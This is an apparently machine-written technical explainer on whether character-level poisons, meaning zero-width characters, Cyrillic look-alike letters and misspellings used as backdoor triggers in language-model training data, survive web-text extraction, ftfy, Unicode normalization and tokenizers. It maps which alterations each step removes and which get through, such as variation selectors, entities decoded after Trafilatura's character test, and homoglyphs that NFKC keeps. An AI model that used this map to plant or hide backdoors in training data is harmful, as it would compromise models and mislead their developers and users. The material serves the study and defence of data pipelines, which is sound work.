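# Do character-level poisons survive the cleaning of web text for language-model training?

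## What is a character-level poison, and what does a web page go through before training?

Large language models learn by predicting text, most of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can try to get text into a future model's training data. Data poisoning means doing this to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is a poisoning attack in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then produces the behaviour or text that the poison taught it, called the payload. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) similarly distinguishes ordinary poisoning, which damages a model's performance, from a backdoor, which leaves performance unchanged until the attacker activates the trigger.

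A character-level poison is training text altered with invisible characters, look-alike letters or deliberate misspellings so that a model learns a hidden response to them, called a backdoor. The wording of the page can stay the same. Researchers have built such backdoors with triggers made by changing characters inside a single word (*BadNL*, 2020) and with triggers made of look-alike letters (*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, 2021). Web text passes through a series of cleaning programs before any model trains on it. Engineers wrote most of these programs to remove menus, spam and duplicates, not poison, but any of them may still discard the page or strip out the altered characters.

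### Code points and the three kinds of alteration

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all web text, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+0065 for the Latin small letter "e". A font supplies the shape that a reader sees. Two code points can share a shape, and some have no shape, so two strings may look identical on screen but differ when a program compares them.

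In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) developed a family of attacks that exploit this gap between stored and displayed text. Their Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none. Replacing one Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same made Google Translate output the Russian word for "father". These attacks changed the input to a finished system, not its training data. The researchers' project website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, mentions only in passing that the same changes can poison training data.

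Their taxonomy has four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. Reorderings display letters in a different order from the stored one, using the control codes that let Hebrew or Arabic appear inside an English sentence. Deletions use codes such as backspace to hide letters that are still in the file. Both depend on codes that display nothing, so a program that removes those codes exposes the stored letters, jumbled or with extras. Misspellings fall outside the taxonomy because a reader can see them. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a study of software that detects machine-written text, tests typos, homoglyphs and format characters side by side. That grouping is more useful for studying cleaning, since a rule that catches one of these kinds may have no effect on another.

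An invisible character is a code point that normally displays nothing. The best-known example is the zero-width space, U+200B. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for scanned books, explains its legitimate use, which is to mark possible word and line breaks in languages that put no visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. Most invisible characters belong to the Unicode category Cf, whose members are called format characters. However, the Arabic number sign is a format character with a visible shape, and variation selectors, which choose between forms of a symbol, are invisible but belong to a different category.

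The class is also larger than the few zero-width characters programmers tend to know. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) displayed 235 code points from Unicode's control and format categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. They excluded every character that showed a glyph or disturbed the layout, which left 130. A cleaning rule that lists only three or four zero-width characters therefore misses nearly all of the 130.

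A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code point, such as Cyrillic and Latin "a". *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text corpora, borrows a definition from the linguists Moran and Cysouw, who add that the two characters have different "character semantics", meaning that software treats them as different letters, with different alphabets and sorting rules. The resemblance depends on the font, and both characters can come from the same alphabet. Boucher and colleagues trace the trick back to July 2000, when scammers used a fake PayPal address that ended in a capital "I" instead of a small "l". A filter that looks for foreign letters in English text would not flag that address.

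An edited character is an ordinary letter that someone has inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced, leaving a visible misspelling. The edit introduces no unusual code points, so rules that delete or convert special characters don't affect it. The misspelling also looks the same as the accidental typos that are common on the web.

### A running example

Take a harmless English page of 500 words in which the word "review" appears once, and make three versions of it.

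| Version | What a reader sees | What the file stores | Size in UTF-8, the usual web encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space inside the word | review | seven code points, one of them invisible | 9 bytes |
| Cyrillic "е" in place of one Latin "e" | review | six code points, one from another alphabet | 7 bytes |
| Two letters swapped | reveiw | six ordinary Latin letters | 6 bytes |

The unaltered word has six code points and takes six bytes. A plain search for "review" misses the altered word in all three versions. None of the pages is a poison, because none carries a payload. A real poison would pair the altered word with a response and repeat that pairing across many pages. Only about one character in three thousand is different, so a filter that scores the page as a whole has very little evidence of the change.

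Whether such a small change reaches a model depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the numbered units a model reads. Pajola and Conti studied systems with fixed vocabularies, where a word broken up by a zero-width character may become a single "unknown" unit. They tested 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and 11 were vulnerable to such insertions. Most current language models use tokenizers that instead split unfamiliar text into smaller and smaller fragments. Li and colleagues passed their 130 invisible characters through ten tokenizers. Only the small T5 model's tokenizer ignored any of them, and it ignored six. So a model can almost always learn from an invisible character that remains in its training text.

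### From crawled page to training text

First, a program called a crawler downloads the page and stores its HTML, the code that describes a web page. Most public training datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of such downloads. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the dataset Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Dataset builders usually check page addresses against blocklists early on to remove known spam or adult sites.

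Text extraction comes next. Programs such as Trafilatura and Resiliparse turn the HTML into plain text and remove menus, navigation links and other boilerplate.

Some pipelines then repair encoding errors, where an earlier program decoded text wrongly and turned, for example, an accented letter into a pair of stray symbols. They may also normalize the text, converting different encodings of the same or similar text to one form. The standard form NFC, for instance, joins a letter and a separately stored accent into one code point. NFKC does the same and also replaces variants such as full-width letters with their plain counterparts.

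The next step in a pipeline for English is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates the language of each page. Graf and colleagues ran a version of Dolma 3's filtering that keeps a page only if the classifier's probability for English is above 0.65 and the page contains at least two stop words (very common words like "the" and "of").

Quality filtering uses simple rules to check a document's length, the length of its words, its ratio of symbols to words and its repetition. Many newer pipelines also use a learned classifier to score each page for quality and reject those below a threshold. Dolma 3 sets a separate threshold for each topic.

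Deduplication removes repeated documents. Exact methods look for identical text. Near-duplicate methods such as MinHash compare compact fingerprints of the short word sequences in each document, so they also catch copies with small differences.

Builders increasingly use another language model to rewrite some of the remaining pages, and they train on the rewritten text. Finally, the tokenizer converts the resulting text into numbers.

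Builders do not all follow this order, and a dataset may skip some steps. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which ran text from several sources through common filters, outlines how C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline (the filtered version of DCLM) were filtered. The Dolma 3 row is based on the filters that Graf and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Source of the plain text | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | the full page | language identification, rules for single lines (including one on closing punctuation), blocked-word list, deduplication |
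| FineWeb | Trafilatura, after an address filter | language identification, three sets of repetition and quality rules, near-duplicate removal |
| DCLM-baseline | Resiliparse | rule-based filters, deduplication, learned quality classifier |
| Dolma 3 | Resiliparse | rule-based filters, English filter, learned quality classifier; also document deduplication |

No step in the table cleans Unicode. However, the outlines are brief, and an extraction program or software library could normalize Unicode without the outline mentioning it. We can only find out by reading the code or testing its output.

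These four datasets stand in for commercial pipelines. Li and colleagues say they tested public recipes because commercial developers do not disclose their exact preprocessing. The the public recipes are a reasonable but loose substitute, since a company could delete every format character with one line of code, or run a lighter pipeline than FineWeb's, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

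### Two senses of survival

Poisoned text can "survive" filtering in two senses. Document survival means that the altered document is still in the dataset, whether or not its altered characters are. Character survival means that the altered characters are still in the text that the model trains on. Graf and colleagues study document survival. They estimate an inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training dataset, and they calculate it for documents. Their poison consists of ordinary sentences, so they can treat a surviving document as a surviving poison. When the poison is a single zero-width space, the document can stay in the dataset after the poison has been removed.

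The pipeline can thus do one of three things with an altered page. It may keep the page unchanged, so that "review" still contains its zero-width space. It may keep the page but remove the alteration, so that the model trains on the ordinary word. Or it may drop the page. Whether cleaning removes an alteration depends on the kind of alteration. A routine that deletes zero-width spaces cleans the first version of the example page but does not change the Cyrillic letter or the misspelling.

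*Institutional Books* is an example of the middle outcome. Its pipeline deletes U+200B from all the text it stores, because scanning software sometimes emits the character at random. It also makes a more heavily normalized copy of each passage, with NFKC applied, but uses that copy only to decide whether two passages match and never stores it. A reader who sees NFKC, or the removal of punctuation and accents, in a pipeline's description can easily conclude that the training text is clean, when the program may have normalized only a copy used for comparison and left the original unchanged.

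It is just as easy to mistake dropping a document for cleaning it. Li and colleagues note that some pipelines may give text with invisible characters a lower quality score and drop it as a result. They count this separately because the filter removes whole documents and doesn't change the ones it keeps.

How cleaning damages an attack depends on where the altered characters are. If they form only the trigger, cleaning turns it back into an ordinary word but leaves the payload on the page in plain letters. The attacker then no longer has a secret trigger, though the model may still weakly associate the payload with that common word, in competition with the word's normal uses. If the payload also consists of invisible characters, cleaning removes it too.

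### Easily stripped, or hard to remove?

Published claims about what happens to such characters conflict. *LexiMark* (2025), which proposes marking text by substituting words, calls look-alike characters easy to remove because a program can map each one to its standard counterpart.

To protect detectors of AI-written text, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and then applied NFKC normalization. This restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters byte for byte, so deliberate cleaning can remove these characters from English text.

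By contrast, Li and colleagues reported at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that marks made of invisible characters survived six data-preparation pipelines, including those of C4 and FineWeb. The marks have a benign purpose. An author hides an invisible sequence in a document and later prompts a model with the first part. If the model completes the sequence, that would suggest it had trained on the document. The sequence works as a backdoor, with the first part as the trigger and the rest as the payload, so the result also applies to poisons built the same way.

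Much of the conflict comes from the difference between what a pipeline could remove and what it does remove. *LexiMark* considers an adversary who wants the marks gone, while Li and colleagues assume a developer who applies standard processing and doesn't deliberately look for them. The claims also concern different characters, since the remark in *LexiMark* is about homoglyphs and the pipeline test used invisible characters and no homoglyphs. Neither covers a misspelling like "reveiw".

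## Do altered characters survive text extraction from HTML?

Whether altered characters survive extraction depends on the program that converts the page. Trafilatura, the extractor used for FineWeb, has a function that deletes nearly all control and format characters, including the zero-width space. The function leaves look-alike letters and misspellings unchanged. It has not been established how Resiliparse (used for DCLM and Dolma 3) or the full-page conversion used for C4 treats individual characters.

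### What the crawler saves

Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends, before any of the page's scripts run. Other crawlers open each page in an automated browser and save it after the scripts finish. Graf and colleagues examined both designs and found that the choice affects whether a crawler captures content that outsiders place on a page. Reader comments generally appear as plain text in the original HTML, so both kinds of crawler capture them. Scripts load advertisements later, and the original HTML holds only empty containers for them. An altered word in such an advertisement therefore never enters a dataset built from Common Crawl.

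### From bytes to characters

An extractor must first identify the encoding of the saved bytes. Trafilatura decompresses the page if necessary and tests whether the whole page is valid UTF-8. If it is, Trafilatura decodes it as UTF-8, and all three altered versions of "review" remain intact. If it isn't, Trafilatura runs detection libraries, one of which samples only the first and last 5,000 bytes of a long page, and tries the encodings they suggest in turn. If all of these fail, it falls back on UTF-8 and inserts a replacement symbol wherever it can't decode the bytes.

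A wrong guess about the encoding can accidentally damage an alteration. One invalid byte makes the whole page fail the UTF-8 test. If the program then decodes the page as Windows-1252, an older Western European encoding, the three bytes of a zero-width space turn into three visible symbols, and the word still differs from the ordinary "review".

Authors can also write a character as an entity, a short code such as "&amp;eacute;" for "é". The HTML parser, which turns the page into a tree of headings, paragraphs and links, replaces each entity with the character it stands for. Later steps therefore treat an invisible character written as an entity the same as one typed directly.

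### Separating the article from the menus

According to Trafilatura's *Python usage* guide, the main function first applies Trafilatura's own rules to extract an article's text, then falls back on two other extraction programs, readability and jusText, if the result is too short. The source code adds a last resort, a simple extraction from the uncleaned page, unless the user has asked for precision over completeness.

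These rules determine which parts of the page are kept. For example, the current version treats a block as a "link farm" if links make up more than 90% of its text. One extra code point in a 500-word article barely changes that ratio, so it is unlikely to affect whether the text is kept. Its position matters much more, because an altered word in a navigation menu is usually removed with the menu, while the same word in the article's second paragraph stays. Comments fall in between, and Resiliparse kept 71.9% of those that Graf and colleagues inserted.

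Trafilatura also offers a simpler function, html2txt, that returns all the text on the page, including navigation and footers. It is separate from the main function, so the steps below may not apply to it.

### What Trafilatura does to each character

Once Trafilatura has chosen the main text, a function called xmltotxt assembles it into plain text and passes it to another function, sanitize, which does most of the cleaning. For plain-text output, the current code works in this order:

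1. Before parsing the HTML, Trafilatura deletes most of the old control codes, including backspace, along with two code points that are invalid in XML.
2. After selecting the main text, it joins the pieces into one string, and sanitize splits that string into lines.
3. In each line, it replaces any leftover entities for a carriage return, a line feed or a no-break space with the characters themselves.
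4. It tests every character in the line and keeps only those that the programming language Python classes as printable or as whitespace.
5. It drops lines that contain nothing but whitespace and joins the rest.
6. Back in xmltotxt, Trafilatura decodes any entities that remain. The main function then converts the result to NFC.

The fourth step determines what happens to most character-level poisons. Python counts a character as non-printable if Unicode classes it as "Other" (which covers control codes, format characters, private-use characters and unassigned code points) or as a "Separator", except for the ordinary space. The whitespace half of the test still keeps the separators and a few control codes, such as the tab. Trafilatura deletes zero-width spaces because they fail both halves of the test. They are format characters and, despite their name, Python does not count them as whitespace.

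In the running example, the function turns the nine-byte "review" back into the ordinary six-byte word. The Cyrillic "е" passes because it is a lowercase letter, so the second version keeps its seven bytes. "Reveiw" also passes because all its letters are Latin.

Trafilatura also removes the codes used for reorderings and deletions, the other two classes in Boucher and colleagues' taxonomy, because the reordering codes are format characters and backspace is a control code. Trafilatura keeps the document, but the text that hid the change is now visibly garbled.

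Some invisible characters get through because Unicode does not class them as control or format characters. Variation selectors are the largest group. Unicode has 256 numbered ones and classes them as marks, like accents, which Python treats as printable. Some blank filler characters from Korean writing count as letters and get through for the same reason. A cleaning rule can catch both groups by using the Unicode property "default ignorable", which marks characters that software should normally display as nothing. Such a rule would also catch legitimate uses of variation selectors, which control the appearance of some emoji and Chinese characters.

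| Alteration | What Trafilatura's plain-text output does with it | Cleaning step that removes what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Format characters, such as the zero-width space | deletes them | none needed |
| Control codes, such as backspace | deletes them, except tabs and line breaks | whitespace cleanup |
| Unusual spaces, such as the no-break space | lets them through the character test | NFKC, which turns most of them into ordinary spaces |
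| Invisible characters classed as marks or letters | keeps them | a rule that deletes default-ignorable characters |
| Homoglyphs from other alphabets | keeps them | a table that maps look-alikes to standard letters |
| Edited characters | keeps them | spelling correction or rewriting |

Because xmltotxt decodes leftover entities after the character test, a character still written as an entity at that point enters the output untested. This can happen by accident when a web-design tutorial displays the code for a zero-width space as an example. Readers of the tutorial see the code, but the extracted text contains the invisible character. A builder can close this small gap by running the character test again on the finished text.

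According to a comment in Trafilatura's code, the test is meant to prevent errors from non-printable characters and characters that XML forbids. It was not written as a defence against poisoning, so it also removes format characters that honest writers need. These include the invisible character that stops two letters from joining in many Persian words, and the one that joins several symbols into a single emoji.

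### Did FineWeb's text pass through this function?

Trafilatura applies its character test to plain-text output, because the main function calls xmltotxt, which ends by calling sanitize. JSON and CSV output take the same route, and XML output goes through a related function that applies the same test. Options that favour precision or leave out comments change which parts of the page Trafilatura selects, but they do not bypass the test.

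The arrangement also predates the current release. An older copy of Trafilatura, preserved in another project's documentation, contains the same printable-or-whitespace test, and its xmltotxt already ends by calling sanitize. That copy does not delete control codes before parsing, but the later test removes them. The older copy also reduces every run of whitespace to one ordinary space, whereas the current xmltotxt calls sanitize with spacing preserved. The 2024 version of the project's main module, *core.py*, on GitHub builds plain text with xmltotxt and then applies NFC. The stable release has the same character test.

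FineWeb's paper appeared in June 2024, and version 2.0.0 of the extractor followed on 3 December, according to its release record (Trafilatura, 2024), so the original FineWeb text came from an earlier version. The exact version and its settings are not established. However, the test is in both the older copy and the current code, and the developers are unlikely to have removed it and then restored it in between. The zero-width spaces on a page therefore very probably did not reach FineWeb by the normal route.

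This is compatible with the test by Li and colleagues, in which FineWeb's cleaning steps removed no invisible characters. They fed in marked sentences rather than HTML pages, so their result does not cover extraction. FineWeb is public, so anyone can check the extraction step by counting the format characters in a sample of its text. If sanitize ran, the count should be close to zero, with leftover entities as the main exception.

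A dataset whose description names Trafilatura may not show this result, because other programmers have rewritten the extractor in faster languages. Docs.rs' *trafilatura 0.2.0*, a Rust version, has a text-trimming function that deletes one format character, the soft hyphen, and applies NFC. The file containing that function has no general test for printable characters, although another part of the program might. A company that switched to such a version for speed might keep zero-width spaces that the Python original deletes.

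### Resiliparse and full-page text

Graf and colleagues ran Resiliparse on their test pages. They describe which parts of a page it discards, but not what it does to the characters in the text it keeps. An extractor can copy that text exactly or clean it, as Trafilatura does. Their experiment could not show which Resiliparse does, because the comments they inserted contained no altered characters.

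It is therefore unclear whether invisible characters survive this step in DCLM and Dolma 3. Homoglyphs and misspellings are more likely to survive, because undoing them would require an extractor to replace one valid letter with another, which goes well beyond separating an article from its menus.

C4 instead takes its text from the full page, so an altered word in a menu or footer can get through extraction, though C4's later rules for single lines may remove it. Here too, it is not established whether the conversion to plain text deletes invisible format characters.

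A researcher could answer the question for either program with a short test: putting one character from each class into an otherwise plain HTML page, running the extractor and comparing the code points before and after. The test would have to use the same version and settings as the dataset in question, because an extractor's behavior can change, as Trafilatura's treatment of spaces has.

### Do websites remove the characters first?

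A website may clean the text its users submit before any extractor processes the page. Li and colleagues tested this on four sites that dataset builders commonly use. They inserted their 130 invisible characters into posts, articles or documents, then tried to recover them by copying the displayed text and by inspecting the page's source code.

| Website | Recovered by copy and paste | Found in the page's source code |
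|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 130 | 130 |
| GitHub | 130 | 130 |
| LinkedIn | 130 | 25 directly, 105 in escaped form |
| Reddit | 130 | 130 in escaped form |

"Escaped" means that the site had replaced the character with a code for it. Li and colleagues could still recover all the information from those codes. Whether an extractor would recover the character depends on the type of code and where it appears. A parser converts an HTML entity in the article text back into the character, but it does not decode the escape sequences that programming languages use. If the text is inside a script, an extractor that looks for paragraphs may miss it.

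None of the four sites deleted the characters. But Li and colleagues inspected the pages' source code as a stand-in for scraping and did not run an extractor on them. All 130 are control or format characters, so Trafilatura would delete every one that Python doesn't class as whitespace. A zero-width space can therefore survive on Wikipedia and still be deleted when Trafilatura converts the article. The test did not include variation selectors, which Trafilatura keeps.

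A crawler won't necessarily collect a character that appears on a site. Graf and colleagues note that many sites keep crawlers out through published instructions, limits on requests or legal agreements.

### Text from PDF files

Far fewer invisible characters survive extraction from PDFs. Li and colleagues created a PDF with the Python library ReportLab and extracted its text with PyMuPDF. With the font DejaVuSans, 20 of the 130 characters stayed invisible on the page and appeared in the extracted text. With Helvetica, the file contained only two of the 130.

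The font matters because a PDF mainly stores instructions for drawing shapes. A web page can store a code point that has no shape, but a program that writes a PDF may have nothing to draw for it and leave it out. The character can be lost when someone creates the PDF, before any dataset builder processes it.

Which characters survive also depends on the program that reads the file. Li and colleagues copied text from the DejaVuSans version in five viewers. Gmail's built-in viewer and Evince, a Linux viewer, returned all 20 remaining characters. Chrome returned 19, Acrobat Reader six and Firefox none. These figures come from one way of producing a PDF, and a different library or font could preserve other characters.

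Li and colleagues did not put homoglyphs or misspellings into their PDFs. Both have visible shapes, so they avoid the problem that eliminates most invisible characters. A misspelling needs only letters that the document already uses, but a Cyrillic homoglyph needs a font that includes Cyrillic and a record in the file of which code point the shape represents. Without that record, an extraction program may return the wrong letter or none.

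## What do encoding repair and Unicode normalization remove?

Encoding repair and standard normalization leave most character-level alterations in place. The repair library ftfy keeps the zero-width space, and none of the four Unicode normalization forms turns a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one or corrects a misspelling. Stronger cleaning damages some legitimate text, and some pipelines apply it only to a temporary copy that no model trains on.

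### How ftfy repairs garbled text

Decoding text with the wrong encoding produces garbled characters called mojibake. UTF-8 stores "ö" as two bytes, so a program that reads those bytes as Latin-1, an older encoding with one byte per character, displays "schÃ¶n" instead of "schön".

The Python library ftfy ("fixes text for you") looks for sequences typical of misread UTF-8, converts them back into bytes using the encoding that the earlier program wrongly assumed, and decodes those bytes as UTF-8. An older ftfy manual describes a test on 30.88 million tweets from April 2015, in which the repair step changed about one tweet in 8,500 and damaged correct text once. The developers checked 1,000 of those changes, and 980 had restored the text correctly.

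A single zero-width space, Cyrillic letter or misspelling does not look like mojibake, so this step leaves all three versions of "review" unchanged. If an extractor has misread a zero-width space as three visible symbols, ftfy may even turn them back into the invisible character. It also decodes leftover HTML entities, unless the text contains a "<" sign. A builder who wants to delete invisible characters should therefore do so after running ftfy.

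### What ftfy changes by default

ftfy's main function performs several operations, including encoding repair, and runs the whole sequence again if any of them changes the text. The table compares the defaults in ftfy's current configuration guide with those in NVIDIA's *unicode reformatter* documentation, which covers an ftfy wrapper in NeMo Curator, the company's data-preparation toolkit.

| Operation | ftfy | NeMo Curator |
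|---|---|---|
| Repair misread encodings | on | on |
| Decode HTML entities | automatic | automatic |
| Remove codes that color text in a terminal | on | on |
| Rejoin or replace surrogates (half-characters from an older encoding) | on | on |
| Delete certain control characters | on | on |
| Split Latin ligatures, such as a joined "fi" | on | off |
| Convert full-width letters to standard width | on | off |
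| Straighten curly quotation marks | on | off |
| Standardize line breaks | on | off |
| Normalize | NFC | none |

ftfy's operation for deleting control characters removes only some invisible characters. According to ftfy's *“Fixer” functions* page, it removes most of the old ASCII control codes, six deprecated Arabic controls, three annotation marks, the object replacement character and the byte order mark. By design, it keeps joiners, direction marks and the tag characters that some flag emoji use.

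The page does not mention the zero-width space (U+200B) in either list, and the character is not among the 40 code points in the deletion set in Debian's copy of *chardata.py* from ftfy 6.3.1. Only ten of the 40 are format characters, of which Unicode has about 170. These ten include the seven characters that the Pile's pipeline removes. The version of "review" with a zero-width space therefore goes through ftfy unchanged, although Trafilatura would have deleted the character earlier.

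The effect of ftfy also depends on its version. Before version 4.0, ftfy applied NFKC by default. Version 5 deleted tag characters, which the current version keeps. If a dataset description only mentions "ftfy", readers can't tell which characters the builder removed.

Anyone who builds a dataset with NeMo Curator can run ftfy on it, but a particular dataset may not have gone through that step. The published outlines of C4, FineWeb, DCLM-baseline and Dolma 3 list no such step. It is not established which other large public datasets used ftfy, or with what settings.

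### The four normalization forms

An "é" can be one code point or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. Unicode defines these sequences as canonically equivalent because they represent the same character and should look the same. It also has a looser relation, compatibility equivalence, for characters that may differ in appearance or meaning, such as "³" and "3".

The four Unicode normalization forms differ in two ways, as Moe and Roald explain in *Stringalign* (2026), a paper about a tool for comparing transcriptions. Forms ending in D split characters into as many parts as possible, while forms ending in C split them and then rejoin the parts. Forms with a K also replace compatibility variants with their plain counterparts.

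Only three characters in Unicode come out differently under all four forms, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ. One is "ẛ", an old-fashioned long s with a dot above it:

| Form | Parts | Compatibility variants | Result for "ẛ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | split | kept | long s, then a combining dot |
| NFC | joined | kept | "ẛ", unchanged |
| NFKD | split | replaced | ordinary s, then a combining dot |
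| NFKC | joined | replaced | "ṡ", an ordinary s with a dot |

NFC mainly undoes alterations that change how an accented letter is stored. It also merges a few characters that Unicode encoded twice, such as the Kelvin sign and the capital K. Much of the web is already in NFC, so this step changes little on a typical page.

NFKC removes more. It converts full-width letters, most unusual spaces and the styled letters of mathematical notation into their plain equivalents, and it turns "10³" into "103". The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, where losing such distinctions does less harm. Neither form deletes the zero-width space, because Unicode gives it no simpler equivalent.

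### Why a Cyrillic letter stays Cyrillic

Both kinds of equivalence connect different encodings or variants of a character. Cyrillic "е" and Latin "e" are separate letters that share a shape, so Unicode defines no equivalence between them. If NFKC converted the Cyrillic letter to the Latin one, it would corrupt ordinary Russian text, for example by putting a Latin letter in the middle of "нет" ("no").

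Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) found in *The Lies Characters Tell* that normalization helps little. They put look-alike letters, mostly Cyrillic, into 28,746 tweets, copying patterns found in real offensive posts. They then tried to restore the originals and scored the results by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Treatment | Average similarity to the original tweets |
|---|---|
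| None | 0.64 |
| NFC | 0.64 |
| NFKD | 0.62 |
| cyrtranslit, a Cyrillic-to-Latin converter | 0.77 |
| Unidecode, a general converter to plain Latin letters | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to replace the look-alikes | 0.96 |

NFKC would do no better than NFKD here, since it only rejoins what NFKD has split. The two converters recover part of the text. They work mainly by sound, so they turn the Cyrillic "р", which looks like a Latin "p", into an "r".

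### Mapping look-alikes with a table

To recognize look-alikes by shape, a program needs a separate table. Unicode publishes one with its Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, edited by Davis and Suignard (2025). The table assigns each confusable character a prototype, which is one or more characters that stand for its shape. A program uses the prototypes to compute a "skeleton" of a string. For text without right-to-left characters, it works as follows:

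1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. The version of "review" with a zero-width space matches the ordinary word because of step 2, and the version with a Cyrillic letter matches because of step 3. "Reveiw" does not match, because its letters are in a different order.

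The skeleton is meant for comparison and would make poor training text. The digit 1, for example, becomes a lowercase "l", so the training text would contain no 1s. Davis and Suignard describe a skeleton as an intermediate form, "similar to a hashcode", and warn that it can change between Unicode versions.

To repair the text itself, a dataset builder needs a narrower table of look-alike letters, such as the 47 pairs in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, and a rule for when to apply it, or the program will damage Russian and Greek text. One option is to convert letters only in words that mix alphabets. Unicode's test for this checks whether any single writing system contains all the characters in a string. It catches "paypal" with one Cyrillic "а", but misses an imitation of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Of the 2,433 altered spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected from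 real tweets, 172 consisted entirely of look-alikes. To catch these, a program has to compare each word with the surrounding text, since a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence is suspicious.

Any fixed table of look-alike characters also needs updating. Cooper and colleagues found previously unseen look-alikes in every year of tweets from 2009 to 2022.

### Which operation removes which alteration?

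The next table covers each operation separately. "Other invisible characters" are invisible characters outside the format category, such as variation selectors. "Styled letters" are compatibility variants, such as full-width or mathematical letters.

| Operation | Format characters | Other invisible characters | Styled letters | Homoglyphs from another alphabet | Edited characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
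| NFC | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| NFKC | keeps | keeps | replaces | keeps | keeps |
| ftfy, default settings | deletes ten, keeps the rest | deletes most ASCII control codes, keeps variation selectors | replaces full-width letters and Latin ligatures | keeps | keeps |
| Deleting format characters | deletes | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Unicode's confusables skeleton | deletes default-ignorable ones | deletes default-ignorable ones | replaces those in its table | replaces those in its table | keeps, unless the swapped characters look alike |
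| Spelling correction | depends on the program | depends on the program | depends on the program | depends on the program | repairs many |

Spelling correction is the only operation here aimed at edited characters. It would probably turn "reveiw" into "review", but it would also change unusual surnames, brand names, dialect and quoted mistakes. A model trained on the corrected text would have fewer examples to learn from for understanding users who misspell words.

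No single operation removes every kind of alteration. Deleting format and default-ignorable characters, applying NFKC, and converting look-alikes in mixed-alphabet words would together remove most alterations from English text, but not misspellings or words made entirely of look-alikes.

### The working copy

Programs often normalize text before they score or compare documents. They usually normalize only a working copy and keep the original text for training. For example, a deduplication program should treat two copies of an article as the same if they differ only in capital letters and accents, but the model still needs to learn capitalization and accents from the original text.

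*Institutional Books* uses NFKC in this way when it matches passages. CCNet, an earlier pipeline for Common Crawl, follows the same pattern. It lowercases each paragraph, replaces digits with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and then computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. If the hash is new, CCNet keeps the original paragraph.

Cleaning only a working copy of a document can make an altered document more likely to survive filtering. Suppose a quality filter deletes invisible characters from a copy of a page, scores that copy, and passes on the uncleaned page. A page with an added zero-width space then gets the same score as the unaltered page and keeps the zero-width space. If the filter had scored the uncleaned page, it might have given it a slightly lower score.

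### Normalization inside the tokenizer

The tokenizer can apply one last round of cleaning. Unlike earlier steps, the same tokenizer normally processes users' prompts as well as the training text. If it erases a character, the model can neither learn that character as a trigger nor receive it in a prompt.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, compared 14 widely used tokenizers and listed how each handles Unicode.

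| Normalization | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| None | ByT5, Phi-3, GPT-2, Comma, mBERT, Llama-3.2, Tekken, GPT-4o, BLOOM, Gemma-2 |
| NFC | Qwen-3, Aya |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | XGLM |

Twelve of the 14 tokenizers preserve zero-width characters, either as tokens or as raw bytes. This fits the tokenizer test by Li and colleagues. The two exceptions are the tokenizers of XGLM and mBERT, the multilingual version of Google's BERT. Altıntaş and colleagues describe how these two handle zero-width characters as "Normalized/Removed".

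That label covers two different outcomes. A tokenizer that deletes a zero-width space from the middle of "review" restores the ordinary word, but one that replaces it with an ordinary space splits the word into two pieces, which a model could still learn as a trigger. BERT's published text cleaner deletes control and format characters before it splits the text into words. XGLM must apply some rule beyond NFKC, because NFKC alone would have kept the character.

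Altıntaş and colleagues also trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, and tested them on questions written with styled Unicode characters. On average, the models lost 53% of their accuracy relative to the same questions in plain text. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%, because NFKC had turned most of the styled characters into plain ones. This conversion also prevents the model from writing styled text faithfully. A poison therefore cannot use styled letters as a distinct trigger in a model with this tokenizer, but it could still use a Cyrillic letter, which NFKC does not change.

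Text processing can differ between training and serving. If a company reimplements a tokenizer for speed and leaves out its normalization step, the model receives characters that the original tokenizer would have changed. If a company's chat website strips invisible characters but its programming interface doesn't, a trigger that fails on the website could still work through the programming interface. Testing only one route could therefore miss a backdoor.

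### What stricter cleaning would cost

Deleting all format characters does little harm to English text but damages text in several other languages. Davis and Suignard give a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "names" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. In Malayalam, the word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without the same character. Deleting the zero-width joiner from the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka breaks up the letter cluster in "Sri". A model trained on text without these characters would learn to write the damaged forms.

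Some emoji need joiners too. ftfy stopped deleting tag characters because they distinguish the flag of Wales emoji from other flags.

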